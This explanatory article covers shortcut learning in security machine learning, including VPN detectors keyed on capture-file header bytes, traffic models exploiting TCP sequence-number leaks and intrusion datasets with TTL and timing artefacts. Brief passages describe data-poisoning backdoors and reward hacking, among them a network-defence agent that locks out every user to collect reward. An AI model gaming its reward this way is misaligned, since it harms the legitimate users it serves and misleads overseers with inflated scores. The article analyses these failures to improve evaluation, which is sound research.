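# Unintended and exploitative solutions learned by machine-learning systems in security applications

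## How a security model can be right for the wrong reason

Machine learning builds software from examples instead of hand-written rules. In computer security, researchers and vendors use it to spot intrusions in network traffic, tell malicious programs (malware) from harmless ones, find weaknesses in source code and check that the person logging in owns the account. Researchers often report very high scores for these systems, but some of those scores depend on a signal that has nothing to do with security, such as the range of addresses the test attacks happened to come from. A decision rule based on such a signal is usually called a *shortcut*. It works on the training and test data but does not perform the intended task, so it fails when conditions change.

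An older name for this behavior, "Clever Hans," comes from animal psychology. Clever Hans was a horse that appeared to understand human language. Careful examination showed that he was reading the questioner's facial expressions and could not answer when he could not see the questioner's face. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey by researchers at TU Darmstadt, defines the horse's trick and the model's shortcut in the same way, as solving a task through unintended cues.

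### What a held-out test can and cannot show

Most of these systems are classifiers, which assign each input to a class such as "attack" or "harmless". They are trained on examples already labelled with a class. Software reduces each example to *features*, measurable properties such as packet length, source address or the permissions an app requests, and a learning algorithm adjusts the model's parameters until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. Before training, the researcher sets aside some of the labelled examples, then tests the trained model on these held-out examples and reports its score in the paper. This test detects a model that has only memorised its training examples, because such a model does badly on new ones.

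Testing on a random split of the data does not catch a shortcut, because the split leaves every quirk of the data collection in both the training and test sets. Suppose that all the attacks came from machines in one laboratory. The test attacks then carry the same laboratory's addresses as the training attacks, so a model that reads only addresses scores high, and so does a model that has learned what attacks look like. *Underspecification* means that many different models fit the training data equally well, so a test score does not show which rule the model learned. More test examples from the same source do not help, because the two rules agree on such *in-distribution* data. They give different results on *out-of-distribution* data, which come from a different source or period.

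The condition has a simple formal statement. Let P_train be the distribution behind both the training and the test set, P_dep the distribution that the system meets in use, y the label (1 for an attack) and s a feature with no bearing on the task. A shortcut through s pays off in testing and fails in use when

P_train(y = 1 | s) ≠ P_train(y = 1), while P_dep(y = 1 | s) ≈ P_dep(y = 1).

Knowing s helps predict the label only in the laboratory, not in the field. A held-out score estimates the error under the training distribution P_train and does not depend on the deployment distribution P_dep.

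The Darmstadt survey also distinguishes faults in the data from faults in the model. A *spurious correlation* is a link between the label and a feature that is irrelevant to the intended task. It becomes a shortcut only when a model bases its decisions on it. Even a perfect correlation can be spurious. Some of these links exist in the world, since photographs of water birds often have water in the background. In security, the usual cause is sampling, so the term mostly means a link that comes from how the data was collected rather than from the security problem. An *artefact* is a trace left by the collection or simulation process, such as a header present in only one class.

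Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, give the example of an intrusion detector whose training data contain many attacks from one network region. The model may learn that region's range of IP addresses instead of a general pattern of attack. Whether this is a fault depends on the detector's purpose, since the address range is a good signal for an operator who only wants to block one hostile network. Arp and colleagues therefore advise researchers to define the objective in advance and check the learned correlations against it.

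Researchers measured how much a shortcut can contribute to a model's accuracy at identifying who wrote a piece of code. They used 1,632 C++ files by 204 entrants in Google's 2017 Code Jam. Because the competition rewards speed, most entrants copy a personal template into every file, and much of the template goes unused. When the researchers removed unused code from the test files alone, the accuracy of two leading attribution methods fell by 48%. After retraining on files without unused code, accuracy was only 6% and 7% below the original level. The remaining code therefore contained usable evidence of personal style, but the original models had relied on the templates.

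According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, models learn shortcuts partly because training minimises error on the labels without restricting how they do it. If the shortcut is easier to learn than the relevant features, training tends to find it first. The same happens when the relevant features are noisier than the spurious ones, because the shortcut is then the better predictor on the training data. Very large models can also memorise the few training examples that contradict the shortcut, which lets them fit those examples while still relying on it.

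### Scores, and what rare attacks do to them

A few measures recur throughout the literature. The *true-positive rate*, also called recall, is the share of attacks that a system flags. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless items that it flags. *Precision* is the share of alarms that are real attacks, and *F1* is the harmonic mean of precision and the true-positive rate, which is high only when both are. *Accuracy* is the share of all decisions that are correct. Most detectors produce a score and raise an alarm when it exceeds a threshold. The *ROC curve* plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate for every threshold, and the area under it (*AUC*) is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

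A shortcut can score well on a test set. In a hypothetical test of the address-range detector, 950 of 1,000 attacks and 90 of 9,000 harmless connections come from the range. A rule that flags every connection from the range, and no others, has a true-positive rate of 95%, a false-positive rate of 1%, a precision of 91% and an F1 of 0.93. If the attackers then move so that only 1% of attacks come from the range, the true-positive rate drops to 1%. This equals the false-positive rate, so an alarm no longer carries any information about whether a connection is an attack.

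Precision can also drop sharply when a model has not learned a shortcut. Arp and colleagues consider a detector that flags 99% of attacks and 1% of harmless events, on a network with one attack for every 100 harmless events. Among 10,000 harmless events there are 100 attacks. The detector catches 99 of them and raises 100 false alarms, so slightly more than half of its alarms are wrong, even though its accuracy is 99%. On a test set with equal numbers of attacks and harmless events, the same detector would have a precision of 99%. Overlooking this effect is called the *base-rate fallacy*.

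A model's precision may fall between the laboratory and the field only because attacks are rarer in the field. The true-positive rate does not depend on the ratio of attacks to harmless events, so a large fall in that rate suggests that the attacks themselves have changed or that the model learned a rule unrelated to them.

### Drift, evasion, label errors and backdoors

Several other failures produce the same symptom, a good test score followed by poor performance, and they call for different remedies.

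*Concept drift* is a change over time in the relation between features and labels, as attackers adopt new methods and software changes. A detector that suffers from drift may have learned something about attacks that used to be true, whereas a shortcut never had anything to do with attacks. Tests on newer data can expose either problem, so the two are easy to confuse. Data from the same period but a different source distinguish them better, because drift has had no time to occur. Researchers can also miss drift if they mix past and future samples in the training set, an error that Arp and colleagues class as temporal *data snooping*, the use in training of information that would not be available in practice.

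In *evasion*, an attacker changes a malicious input until the model passes it. The altered input is called an *adversarial example*. Such attacks can succeed even against models that have learned no artefact. Evasion also differs from shortcut failure in requiring an attacker, since a shortcut fails as soon as the data change. However, shortcuts may make evasion easier. Arp and colleagues point out that a model relying on only a few features may be easier to evade than one whose designers had security in mind, and a shortcut is often a single feature that the attacker controls. For example, an attacker who works out that a detector relies on addresses can evade it by using a different address, without an optimisation algorithm.

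*Label errors* give the model wrong answers to learn from. Researchers often take malware labels from VirusTotal, which collects verdicts from many antivirus scanners, and these are not always consistent. Arp and colleagues randomly flipped 9.7% of the labels in the training part of DREBIN, a common dataset of Android apps, and F1 fell from 0.95 to 0.73. An off-the-shelf cleaning method found 84% of the flipped labels and brought F1 back to 0.93. Systematic errors are harder to deal with. If a scanner wrongly flags every program made with a certain packaging tool as malware, use of that tool becomes spuriously correlated with the malware label. If the test set contains the same mistake, the model will score better by repeating it.

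A *backdoor* is a shortcut that someone planted deliberately. The attacker adds training examples that tie a chosen trigger to a chosen label, a form of *data poisoning*, and later presents the trigger to get the desired output. The Darmstadt survey classifies poisoning as an intentional source of spurious correlations and careless data collection as an accidental one. The mechanism inside the model is the same in both cases, but the attacker knows about a backdoor's trigger from the start, whereas neither side initially knows about an accidental shortcut and either may find it first.

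### Reward in place of labels

Some security systems learn from a reward instead of labels. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to the next state. Training searches for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that maximises the expected sum of rewards, E[Σ γᵗ rₜ], where a factor γ between 0 and 1 discounts later rewards. Researchers have applied it to tasks such as defending simulated networks and generating malware that evades detection.

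In these systems, the counterpart of the shortcut is *specification gaming*, in which the agent meets the literal objective without achieving what the designer wanted. When the objective is a reward, this is commonly called *reward hacking*. In *SoK*, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) describe a network-defence policy that locks every account, shutting out legitimate users as well as intruders, because the reward does not match the task. They warn that such mismatches are hard to notice because the policy receives high rewards and so appears to perform well.

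A shortcut can satisfy a classifier's literal objective, which is to agree with the labels it has, just as an exploit can satisfy an agent's objective. The fault usually lies in the data for a classifier, but for an agent it lies in the reward or the simulator, where a designer can in principle find it by reading the code before training starts.

### Why security data invite shortcuts

Attacks and harmless samples seldom come from the same source, unlike photographs of cats and dogs, which can come from the same camera. There are few public sources of Android malware, for example, and Arp and colleagues say it is common to combine data from different sources or to use synthetic data. Each source has its own artefacts, so if one supplies most of the malicious samples and another most of the harmless ones, any trace of the source predicts the label. *Taking the Red Pill* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues,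 2023) describes subtler versions of this problem in vulnerability detection, where the way code is collected can skew a dataset towards certain software versions, authors or programming languages.

Privacy and ethics limit the data that security researchers can collect. An organisation's real traffic contains its users' private information, and researchers often cannot attack a live network, so they simulate attacks, which tend to be more regular than real ones. Reliable labels typically do not exist for network attacks or malware, and checking a sample by hand takes time and expertise, so researchers use heuristics and outside services instead. Statistical corrections for biased sampling exist, but several of them require the probability that each item entered the sample, and Arp and colleagues remark that security researchers rarely know it.

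Arp and colleagues found an artefact of this kind in a collection of 39,757 source-code snippets assembled to train detectors of memory errors. Character arrays of length 32 occurred 116 times, and 115 of these were in snippets without a vulnerability. The team then trained VulDeePecker, a neural network that reads each snippet as a sequence of tokens, and computed how much each token contributed to its decisions. Brackets, commas and placeholders for numbers, many of which stood for array sizes, ranked among the most important. A simpler linear model, which used only runs of three tokens and ignored their overall order, detected 96.3% of the vulnerable snippets at a false-positive rate of 2.9%, while VulDeePecker detected 81.8%. The network was therefore probably relying on combinations of telltale tokens rather than the logic of the code.

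The token scores in that experiment came from an *attribution method*, which assigns each input feature a share of the responsibility for one prediction. Researchers can also examine a model with a *surrogate tree*, a small decision tree that learns to copy the model's outputs so that people can read an approximation of its rules. The tree's *fidelity* is how closely it reproduces those outputs. Without such tools, a model is a black box, and security researchers have typically used machine learning this way.

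### How common the problem was in published research

The best-known count of methodological pitfalls in this research covers papers from 2011 to 2020, so it is now dated. Arp and colleagues chose 30 papers from the four leading security conferences, on subjects from malware and intrusion detection to online scams and game bots, and checked each for ten pitfalls. Two reviewers from a pool of six read each paper independently, then discussed it with a third present to settle disputes. They gave papers the benefit of the doubt in unclear cases. The team revised its criteria twice, and each time the reviewers rechecked the papers they had finished. Agreement before the discussions was high (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.832, where values above 0.8 count as reliable).

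Every paper had at least three pitfalls. Unrepresentative data at least partly affected 90% of them, and data snooping 73%. Spurious correlations were present in 20%, or six papers. That figure is best treated as a minimum, because the reviewers counted a pitfall only when the text, code or data made it clear. Spurious correlations were among the pitfalls they more often had to mark as "unclear from text", because some papers made no attempt to explain their models' decisions and so were unlikely to contain evidence of a shortcut.

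The reviewers also contacted 135 authors from the 30 papers, and 49 replied, covering 13 of the papers. All of them accepted that their own paper might have at least one pitfall, and they named 2.77 on average. Their agreement with the specific findings averaged 63%. When asked which pitfalls are common in the field, 92% named lab-only evaluation and 77% named the base-rate fallacy. They did not single out spurious correlations as easy to avoid.

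The study has limits, some of which its authors acknowledge. The selection of papers had some bias, and the sample was only 30 papers, so a single paper changes the share by more than three percentage points. The authors who replied may differ from the majority who did not. All 30 papers came from research, so the 20% figure is not an estimate for commercial products. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2024) repeats these figures without a new count.

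Two later reviews examined related problems. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 72 papers from 2023 and 2024 on large language models in security, and found at least one of nine pitfalls in every paper. Spurious correlations were one of the nine, but not one of the five that each appeared in more than 20% of the papers. This is little evidence of improvement on the earlier figure, because the kind of model and the labelling scheme had both changed; the newer scheme had a separate label for pitfalls that were likely but not proven. For reinforcement learning, McFadden and colleagues reviewed 66 papers from 2018 to 2025 against 11 pitfalls and found an average of 5.8 per paper. They did not count reward hacking separately. The nearest category, an environment that does not correctly represent the security problem, applied fully to 17 papers and partly to another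 six, mostly because of faults in how the papers modelled states and transitions.

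## VPN detectors that read capture-file headers

Encryption hides the contents of network traffic, so an operator cannot read a connection to find out what it carries. Encrypted-traffic classifiers are trained to infer this from what stays visible, mainly packet sizes, timing and the headers needed to deliver each packet. The classes may be applications, websites or families of malware. In the simplest case, the classifier only separates traffic that goes through a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted tunnel that conceals where the user is connecting, from traffic that does not.

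Older classifiers relied on statistics that experts picked by hand. Neural networks can take the raw bytes instead, so nobody decides which bytes the model may use. *Deep Learning for Encrypted Traffic Classification* (2018), an overview of the field, counted taking raw bytes as a strong advantage because new applications keep appearing and old ones change.

### A tree that tests three bytes

One example is a one-dimensional convolutional neural network (1D-CNN) from 2017, which slides small filters along a sequence of bytes. It had been cited 953 times by the end of 2024, according to *When Something Looks Too Good To Be True, It Usually Is!*, a January 2025 editorial by Willinger, Ferreira and colleagues. The network used each of the first 784 bytes of a session as a feature. Its developers trained it on the public ISCX VPN-nonVPN dataset and reported precision and recall of at least 99.9%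 for both classes.

In *AI/ML for Network Security*, Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the network from its published code and data. They then used their tool Trustee to extract a decision tree that approximates the network's rules. The tree had three nodes, each testing one byte, and it matched every decision the network made on the test cases, a fidelity of 1.00.

None of the three bytes has anything to do with VPNs. Each sample is the start of a saved capture file, and the capture software writes its first 40 bytes as metadata. The packet begins at byte 40, counting from zero. In the non-VPN samples, it always starts with an Ethernet header, 14 bytes used to deliver the packet across the local network. In about 90% of the VPN samples, it starts with the IP header instead, so its contents sit 14 bytes earlier and the same position holds different information than in the non-VPN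 samples.

| Byte | VPN samples without an Ethernet header | Non-VPN samples |
|---|---|---|
| 43 | Total length of the IP packet | Fourth byte of the destination's Ethernet address |
| 47 | Fragment offset | Second byte of the source's Ethernet address |
| 49 | Protocol number | Fourth byte of the source's Ethernet address |

(Jacobs and colleagues give the two readings of byte 47 the other way round in their text, but the layout of the headers rules that out.)

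The tree first tests whether byte 49 is at most 17. In the headerless VPN samples, this byte holds the protocol number, which is always 6 (TCP) or 17 (UDP), so they all pass. In the non-VPN samples, it holds part of a network card's hardware address, which is usually a larger number. Two of the machines that generated the non-VPN traffic have 13 and 2 there, so their samples also pass, and the tree uses byte 43 to separate them from the VPN samples.

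The difference may have arisen because capture software often omits Ethernet headers when it records from the virtual interface that a VPN creates on the user's computer. An operator monitoring the network from outside that computer would normally see Ethernet headers on both kinds of traffic, and would see no file header, so the artefact would be useless.

### What happened when the bytes changed

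The tree's perfect match with the network on the test cases does not prove that the network used those three bytes. Jacobs and colleagues checked by overwriting the bytes in the VPN samples with values typical of non-VPN samples. If the tree fully described the network, the network would have classified every altered sample as non-VPN. Its classifications did not change, so the researchers then altered whole ranges of bytes.

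| Bytes altered | Average precision | Average recall | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.959 | 0.956 | 0.955 |
| 43, 47 and 49 | 0.959 | 0.956 | 0.955 |
| 32 to 63 | 0.889 | 0.861 | 0.856 |
| 0 to 63 | 0.831 | 0.757 | 0.734 |
| 0 to 127 | 0.753 | 0.555 | 0.398 |

If the averages weight each class by its size, they match, to within rounding, those of a network that never mistakes a non-VPN sample for a VPN one. On that reading, the network recognised about 90% of the VPN samples before tampering, 69% and then 46% after the two middle changes, and almost none after the last, when it was calling nearly everything non-VPN. This pattern fits the averages better than the coin flip to which Jacobs and colleagues compare the last row. The tenth of VPN samples the network missed before tampering is about the size of the group that has Ethernet headers, but Jacobs and colleagues do not report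 whether these were the same samples.

The second row is the most instructive. One fault in the data collection produced many usable clues, because shifting a packet by 14 bytes changes the contents of almost every later position. The file header probably held another clue. In the two samples that Jacobs and colleagues print, byte 23, which records the link type, is 1 (Ethernet) in one and 101 (IP packets without Ethernet) in the other. A network that has learned several such clues can lose some of them and still give the same answers.

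This limits what a surrogate tree can establish, because its fidelity is measured on the original data, where all the clues agree. A tree with perfect fidelity identifies one rule that is sufficient on that data, but the model may have others. For the same reason, a researcher cannot show that a model is sound by deleting a suspicious feature and finding the score unchanged. Jacobs and colleagues go a little far in taking an unchanged score as a strong sign of further spurious correlations, since a model with many legitimate features would also keep its score after losing one. Somebody still has to examine what the model uses instead.

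The tampering test also has a weakness. Random bytes in an IP header make packets that no real network would carry, so some of the fall in F1 may come from nonsensical input. Jacobs and colleagues themselves advise keeping altered samples realistic. Even so, the last test left 656 of the 784 bytes intact, and those bytes did almost nothing to correct the network's decisions.

### Whether pre-training helped

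Later models avoid this particular artefact. ET-BERT (2022) discards the Ethernet and IP headers, and YaTC (2023) removes the Ethernet header and the IP addresses. Both models first learn from large amounts of unlabelled traffic (*pre-training*), then learn a particular task from labelled examples (*fine-tuning*). ET-BERT adapts the language model BERT. *Talk Like a Packet* (2026), a survey of such models, describes ET-BERT's two pre-training tasks, which are filling in hidden bytes within a burst (a run of consecutive packets from one connection) and predicting whether two pieces of traffic come from the same burst. YaTC arranges the bytes as an image and reconstructs hidden parts of it.

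Researchers hoped that a model with general knowledge of traffic would depend less on the quirks of a small labelled dataset. In *netFound* (2023, since revised several times), Guthula, Beltiukov and colleagues argue that ET-BERT and YaTC fall short because they borrow methods made for text and images. ET-BERT, for example, cuts packets into pieces of fixed size, which can mix neighbouring header fields. They report that their own model, netFound, beat both on Crossmarket, a dataset of mobile-app traffic, and that it resists shortcuts. Independent evidence matters because they were comparing their own model with its competitors.

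In *The Sweet Danger of Sugar*, Zhao, Dettori and colleagues (2025) at the Politecnico di Torino begin by arguing that learning to fill in hidden bytes should teach a model little about the encrypted part of a packet. A language model can guess a missing word because words in a sentence are related, but the bytes of a well-encrypted message have no relationship that a model could learn. The group suspected that the high published scores came from the way researchers had divided the data.

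A *flow* is the sequence of packets exchanged between two programs over one connection. ET-BERT pooled the packets of each class and split them at random, with 80% for training, so most flows had packets in both the training and the test set. TCP makes packets from the same flow easy to match. Each side picks a random 32-bit starting number and counts up from it as it sends data. Every packet carries the sender's current count (the sequence number) and an acknowledgement of the other side's. This pair of numbers has about 2⁶⁴ possible values, and packets from the same flow have values close together. A model can therefore label a test packet by matching it to a training packet from the same flow, which it can't do in real use because the flows are new.

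Zhao and colleagues compared this division with one that keeps each flow entirely in either the training set or the test set. They also *froze* the encoder, the pre-trained part that turns a packet into a list of numbers, and trained only a small classifier on its output. If pre-training had produced useful knowledge, the small classifier should have done well. The task was to identify which of 120 websites a single packet belonged to, and the figures are accuracies in per cent.

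| Model | Packets divided at random, all of the model trained | Flows kept whole, all of the model trained | Flows kept whole, encoder frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| ET-BERT | 97.4 | 28.0 | 10.9 |
| YaTC | 98.2 | 36.6 | 15.5 |
| NetMamba | 97.4 | 40.7 | 8.8 |
| TrafficFormer | 86.0 | 43.7 | 29.7 |
| netFound | 71.0 | 39.9 | 1.9 |
| Pcap-Encoder | 88.6 | 77.3 | 71.0 |

The first two columns differ in more than the leak, because Zhao and colleagues also changed the training set for the whole-flow tests by cutting every class down to the size of the smallest. In a cleaner experiment, they took one trained ET-BERT model and changed only the test packets. When they randomised the sequence numbers, acknowledgement numbers and TCP timestamps (clock readings that a sending machine can add to its packets), accuracy fell from 97.4% to 19.5%. When they randomised these fields in the training packets too,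 accuracy recovered to 52.2%. The model had learned other patterns, much as the 1D-CNN had, and Zhao and colleagues believe that some of these were also leaks.

Pre-training contributed almost nothing to ET-BERT's headline score. The model reached 97.1% even when the researchers replaced its pre-trained weights with random ones before fine-tuning. They also looked at each packet's five nearest neighbours in the encoder's output. Before fine-tuning, 71% of packets had no neighbour from the same website. After fine-tuning, all five neighbours were from the same website for 97% of packets.

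These figures make some models look worse than they are. All but ET-BERT and Pcap-Encoder are designed to take a whole flow as input, so for the packet task Zhao and colleagues gave them copies of a single packet. On whole flows, with no leak and all of the model trained, netFound identified the website 90.8% of the time, NetMamba 78.3%, YaTC 77.3% and ET-BERT 55.3%. The ET-BERT paper reported an F1 of 97.5% for this dataset, but shortcuts may not explain the whole gap. Zhao and colleagues gave the model fewer training examples, and its score rose when they restored the original proportions. The original data may also have included the server name indication (SNI), the unencrypted website name that a browser sends when it opens a connection.

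Zhao and colleagues pre-trained their own model, Pcap-Encoder, to answer questions about packet headers, such as what the destination address is. They present it as the only one with a useful representation, but much of its usefulness comes from IP addresses. Without them, its F1 on the website task (flows kept whole, encoder frozen) fell from 63.7% to 13.0%. Random forests and similar simple models did better both with addresses (78% to 82%) and without (39% to 41%). An address is a reasonable clue to a website as long as the site stays on the same servers, so Zhao and colleagues let the designer decide whether to hide addresses. Pcap-Encoder also separated VPN from other traffic with 99.9% accuracy on the dataset from which the 1D-CNN had learned an unintended solution. They did not repeat that test without addresses, so it is unclear what Pcap-Encoder was using.

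### The developers' own views

The developers of netFound and NetMamba, two of the models that Zhao and colleagues tested, have also written about shortcuts. Guthula and colleagues claim that netFound resists them because its design follows the structure of network protocols. Some evidence suggests that faults in such models can be repaired. *Demystifying Network Foundation Models* (2025) examined four pre-trained models on five datasets and found several weaknesses, including a dependence on packet contents. Addressing these weaknesses raised F1 by up to 0.35 without changing the architecture.

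Willinger and colleagues, who include several of Trustee's developers, examined nine published models with F1 scores close to 1, among them the 1D-CNN, ET-BERT and YaTC, and judged none of them credible. They traced each model's fault to how researchers had collected, generated, represented or used the training data. Their editorial was not peer-reviewed. They describe their search for papers as informal, so their result can't be used to estimate what share of models in the field lack credibility.

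Four researchers at Tsinghua University who also worked on NetMamba agree in *Bias in the Shadows* (Wang, Xie et al., 2026) that models like theirs are prone to shortcuts. They criticize other researchers for either deleting a standard list of suspect fields from every dataset or relying on explanations of one particular model. They propose BiasSeeker, a procedure that examines the data before training.

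### Ranking suspect fields across 19 datasets

BiasSeeker extracts every header field from the raw packets and measures how much each one reveals about the label. The measure is *adjusted mutual information*,

AMI(X, Y) = (I(X; Y) − E[I(X; Y)]) / (max{H(X), H(Y)} − E[I(X; Y)]),

where I(X; Y) is the reduction in uncertainty about the label Y from knowing the field X, E[I(X; Y)] is the reduction to expect by chance if the labels were shuffled, and H is entropy, the uncertainty in one variable alone. A score near 0 means no more association than chance, and 1 means that the field and the label determine each other. An expert then reviews the highest-ranked fields, since a high score may equally come from a legitimate signal.

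Wang and colleagues applied the procedure to 19 public datasets for classifying VPN traffic, malware and encrypted applications. They sorted the suspect fields into three categories:

- *Data-leakage identifiers* are IP addresses, ports and the SNI, which often come close to stating the label. Addresses and ports ranked near the top in all three tasks.
- *Relative artefacts* are sequence numbers, acknowledgement numbers and timestamps. Their absolute values identify a session or machine, while the differences between successive packets carry real information about size and timing.
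- *Task-agnostic fields* are the TCP window size (how much data a receiver is ready to accept), checksums and the time-to-live counter, which depend on the network or the packet's construction more than on the application.

The test for relative artefacts replaced absolute values with differences and measured how far AMI fell. The drop was largest for malware, especially for timestamps, and smallest for VPN traffic. The test for task-agnostic fields compared the same applications on a stable 100 Mbps network and on a 10 Mbps network with packet loss and delays of about 200 milliseconds. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical, was 2.36 for window size, 0.53 for TCP flags and 0.06 for TCP length. A model that has learned typical window sizes on one network is therefore likely to do worse on another.

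There is less evidence on whether models actually use these fields. Wang and colleagues hid fields from only two models, NetMamba and a decision tree, on six of the datasets. Hiding addresses and ports lowered accuracy for both models on all six. Replacing them with random values cut NetMamba's accuracy from 88.5% to 78.2% on the VPN dataset that the 1D-CNN had used, and from 39.1% to 25.5% on a ransomware dataset. The researchers also report that hiding the SNI consistently lowered accuracy, but in their own figures NetMamba improved on three of the six datasets when they replaced the SNI with zeros. On SurfsharkVPN, for example, its accuracy rose from 96.2% to 97.8%.

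The AMI ranking was a poor predictor of how relative artefacts affected NetMamba. It had suggested that sequence and acknowledgement numbers were not strong shortcuts in VPN traffic, but replacing them with zeros lowered NetMamba's accuracy on SurfsharkVPN by more than ten percentage points. Timestamps had looked most suspicious on the two malware datasets, but removing them raised accuracy slightly. AMI scores one field in one packet at a time, whereas NetMamba reads the first five packets of a flow together, so a field that is useful only in combination with others can get a low AMI score.

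Most of these losses are far smaller than ET-BERT's fall from 97.4% to 19.5%, partly because Wang and colleagues kept each flow whole when they divided the data. Sequence numbers therefore could not link a test packet to its own flow in the training set. The same field can be a severe shortcut or nearly harmless, depending on how the data are divided.

For this reason, Wang and colleagues oppose a fixed list of forbidden fields. Some comparisons now use one nonetheless. *When Handshakes Go Dark* (2026), for example, removes the SNI for every method in its tests on strongly encrypted traffic, which at least compares all the methods under the same conditions. In deployment, whether a detector should use a field depends on who controls it. The SNI is a sensible clue for an operator identifying ordinary applications, but malware authors can change it at will.

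## Intrusion detectors that learned how the test attacks were staged

Some intrusion detectors look for the signatures of known attacks. Others, called *anomaly detectors*, learn what normal traffic looks like and raise an alarm at anything unusual. Because real traffic is private and hard to label, researchers usually test both kinds on a small network, where they simulate the users and stage the attacks themselves. They choose the attacking machines, the attack times and the tools, and each choice can leave an artefact that a model learns instead of the attack.

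### Warnings from the DARPA data

MIT's Lincoln Laboratory produced the best-known early dataset of this kind, with funding from DARPA, the US military's research agency. In *The 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation*, Lippmann, Haines and colleagues (2000) describe launching more than 200 attacks of 58 types against a test bed that imitated the traffic of a government site.

In *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data*, Mahoney and Chan (2003) built a deliberately crude anomaly detector for this traffic. It read one byte of the packet that opens each incoming connection, recorded which values occurred in attack-free training traffic, and raised an alarm at any other value. When it read the third byte of the sender's IP address, it detected 79 of 177 attacks (45%) with 43 false alarms. The four best systems in the original evaluation had detected 40%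 to 55% of the attacks they were designed for, with up to 100 false alarms allowed.

The crude detector worked because the simulated network was too regular. Only 29 client addresses appeared in two weeks of attack-free traffic, against 24,924 in real traffic from a university server, so a new address was a strong sign of an attack. Many attack packets also had a *time-to-live* (TTL) value one lower than the background traffic had. The sender sets this counter, and each router on the way reduces it by one. Mahoney and Chan believe that the attacks and the background traffic came from different physical machines, even where both carried the same IP address. When they mixed in real traffic of equal duration, the address rule detected no attacks. The TTL rule detected five instead of 24, and its false alarms rose from four to 43.

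*Outside the Closed World* (Sommer and Paxson, 2010) made a broader argument for caution. *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (Roy and Minu, 2026) summarises it as saying that finding statistical anomalies is not enough to meet an operator's needs, because false alarms burden operators and normal traffic keeps changing. A simulated network hides this problem. If its normal traffic is narrow and stable, almost anything the attacker does differently seems a good basis for a detection rule.

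### How CIC-IDS-2017 was made

Datasets derived from the DARPA data remained in use for well over a decade. The 1999 KDD Cup, a machine-learning competition, used traffic from the 1998 edition, and researchers at the University of New Brunswick published a revised version of the competition data, NSL-KDD, in 2009. The university's Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity later produced CIC-IDS-2017. In *Establishing the Contaminating Effect of Metadata Feature Inclusion*, D'hooge, Verkerken and colleagues (2022) expected CIC-IDS-2017 and its related datasets to replace NSL-KDD as the usual choice.

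Sharafaldin, Lashkari and Ghorbani created the dataset to remedy a lack of adequate data for anomaly detection (*Toward Generating a New Intrusion Detection Dataset and Intrusion Traffic Characterization*, 2018). According to *Machine Learning Topic on Intrusion Detection*, they modelled 25 users' web browsing, file transfers, remote logins and email, and recorded the network from Monday 3 July to Friday 7 July 2017. Monday had only normal traffic. On the other four days, they added attacks in the morning and afternoon, including password guessing, denial of service (flooding a server so that it cannot answer its users), web attacks and Heartbleed.

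The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *IDS 2017* page lists one attacking machine that ran Kali Linux, a system made for security testing, and three that ran Windows. All four were outside the victims' network. Researchers can download the raw packets or a table of 78 features for each flow, such as its duration and the average time between packets.

The staged attacks each came from known machines at known times, which made the data easy to label. It also meant that the sender's address, operating system, position in the network and time of activity could all predict the label.

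### Heartbleed connections that stayed open

Heartbleed exploits a flaw in a widely used encryption library. The attacker sends a short "heartbeat" message but claims that it is much longer, and a vulnerable server pads its reply to the claimed length with whatever is in its memory, which may include secrets. In their second case study, Jacobs and colleagues trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, on the ready-made features of CIC-IDS-2017. It recognised Heartbleed with a precision and recall of 1.000.

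The surrogate tree from Trustee had 899 nodes, too many to read, so the researchers kept only its three most important branches. The tree first tested the size of the largest packet that the server had sent, and predicted Heartbleed if it exceeded about 12,000 bytes. When they removed that feature, the total time between the server's packets took its place and separated the classes almost as well. In the recordings, this total was high because the attacking tool had kept its connection open between heartbeat messages, which the attack doesn't require.

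Jacobs and colleagues then generated 1,000 new Heartbleed attacks with the same tool, but closed each connection as soon as the server had leaked data. The random forest missed all of them.

The result also contradicts the surrogate tree. The new attacks had about the same maximum packet size as the old ones, so the rule at the top of the tree should have caught them. The forest must have relied more on other features, probably those that depend on how long a connection lasts. As with the VPN detector, a surrogate with near-perfect fidelity (0.99) did not predict what the model would do when the features pointed to different labels. Jacobs and colleagues attribute both the packet size and the long total time to the open connections, but in their own test, closing the connection left the packet size much the same. A large response is a direct result of the attack, although the attacker chooses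 its size.

The perfect score and the complete failure both rest on less evidence than they appear to. The test part of the dataset contained as few as three Heartbleed flows, which implies about nine in the training part. To balance the classes, Jacobs and colleagues sampled the rare ones repeatedly, so the forest was trained on many copies of a few connections. The 1,000 new attacks were all variations on a single change, so they show that the forest cannot handle that change, but not that it would miss every other form of Heartbleed.

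### Time-to-live bits and missing packets

A model that reads raw packet headers has far more possible shortcuts. nPrint represents each packet as a fixed series of header bits, with −1 in place of any bit the packet lacks. The detector built on it, nPrintML, takes the first five packets of a flow. At 896 bits per packet, this gives 4,480 features, and software automatically selects and tunes a model for them. Jacobs and colleagues reproduced nPrintML's published result on CIC-IDS-2017, an F1 score of 0.999.

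The surrogate tree began with two bits of the TTL field. Linux normally starts the counter at 64 and Windows at 128. The attacks came from outside the network and the benign traffic from inside, so attack packets had crossed at least one router. A single router is enough to change the bits completely:

| Sender | TTL when recorded | In binary |
|---|---|---|
| Linux, inside | 64 | 01000000 |
| Windows, inside | 128 | 10000000 |
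| Linux, one router away | 63 | 00111111 |
| Windows, one router away | 127 | 01111111 |

(Jacobs and colleagues print the binary forms of 64 and 128 one place too far to the right.)

The third bit from the left is 1 only if the packet has crossed a router, so it separates the attacks from the benign traffic. Among the attack packets, the second bit is 1 only for those sent from Windows, and the distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack was launched from Windows. The tree could therefore identify that attack without using the amount of traffic it sent. Mahoney and Chan found nearly the same artefact in the DARPA data 19 years earlier.

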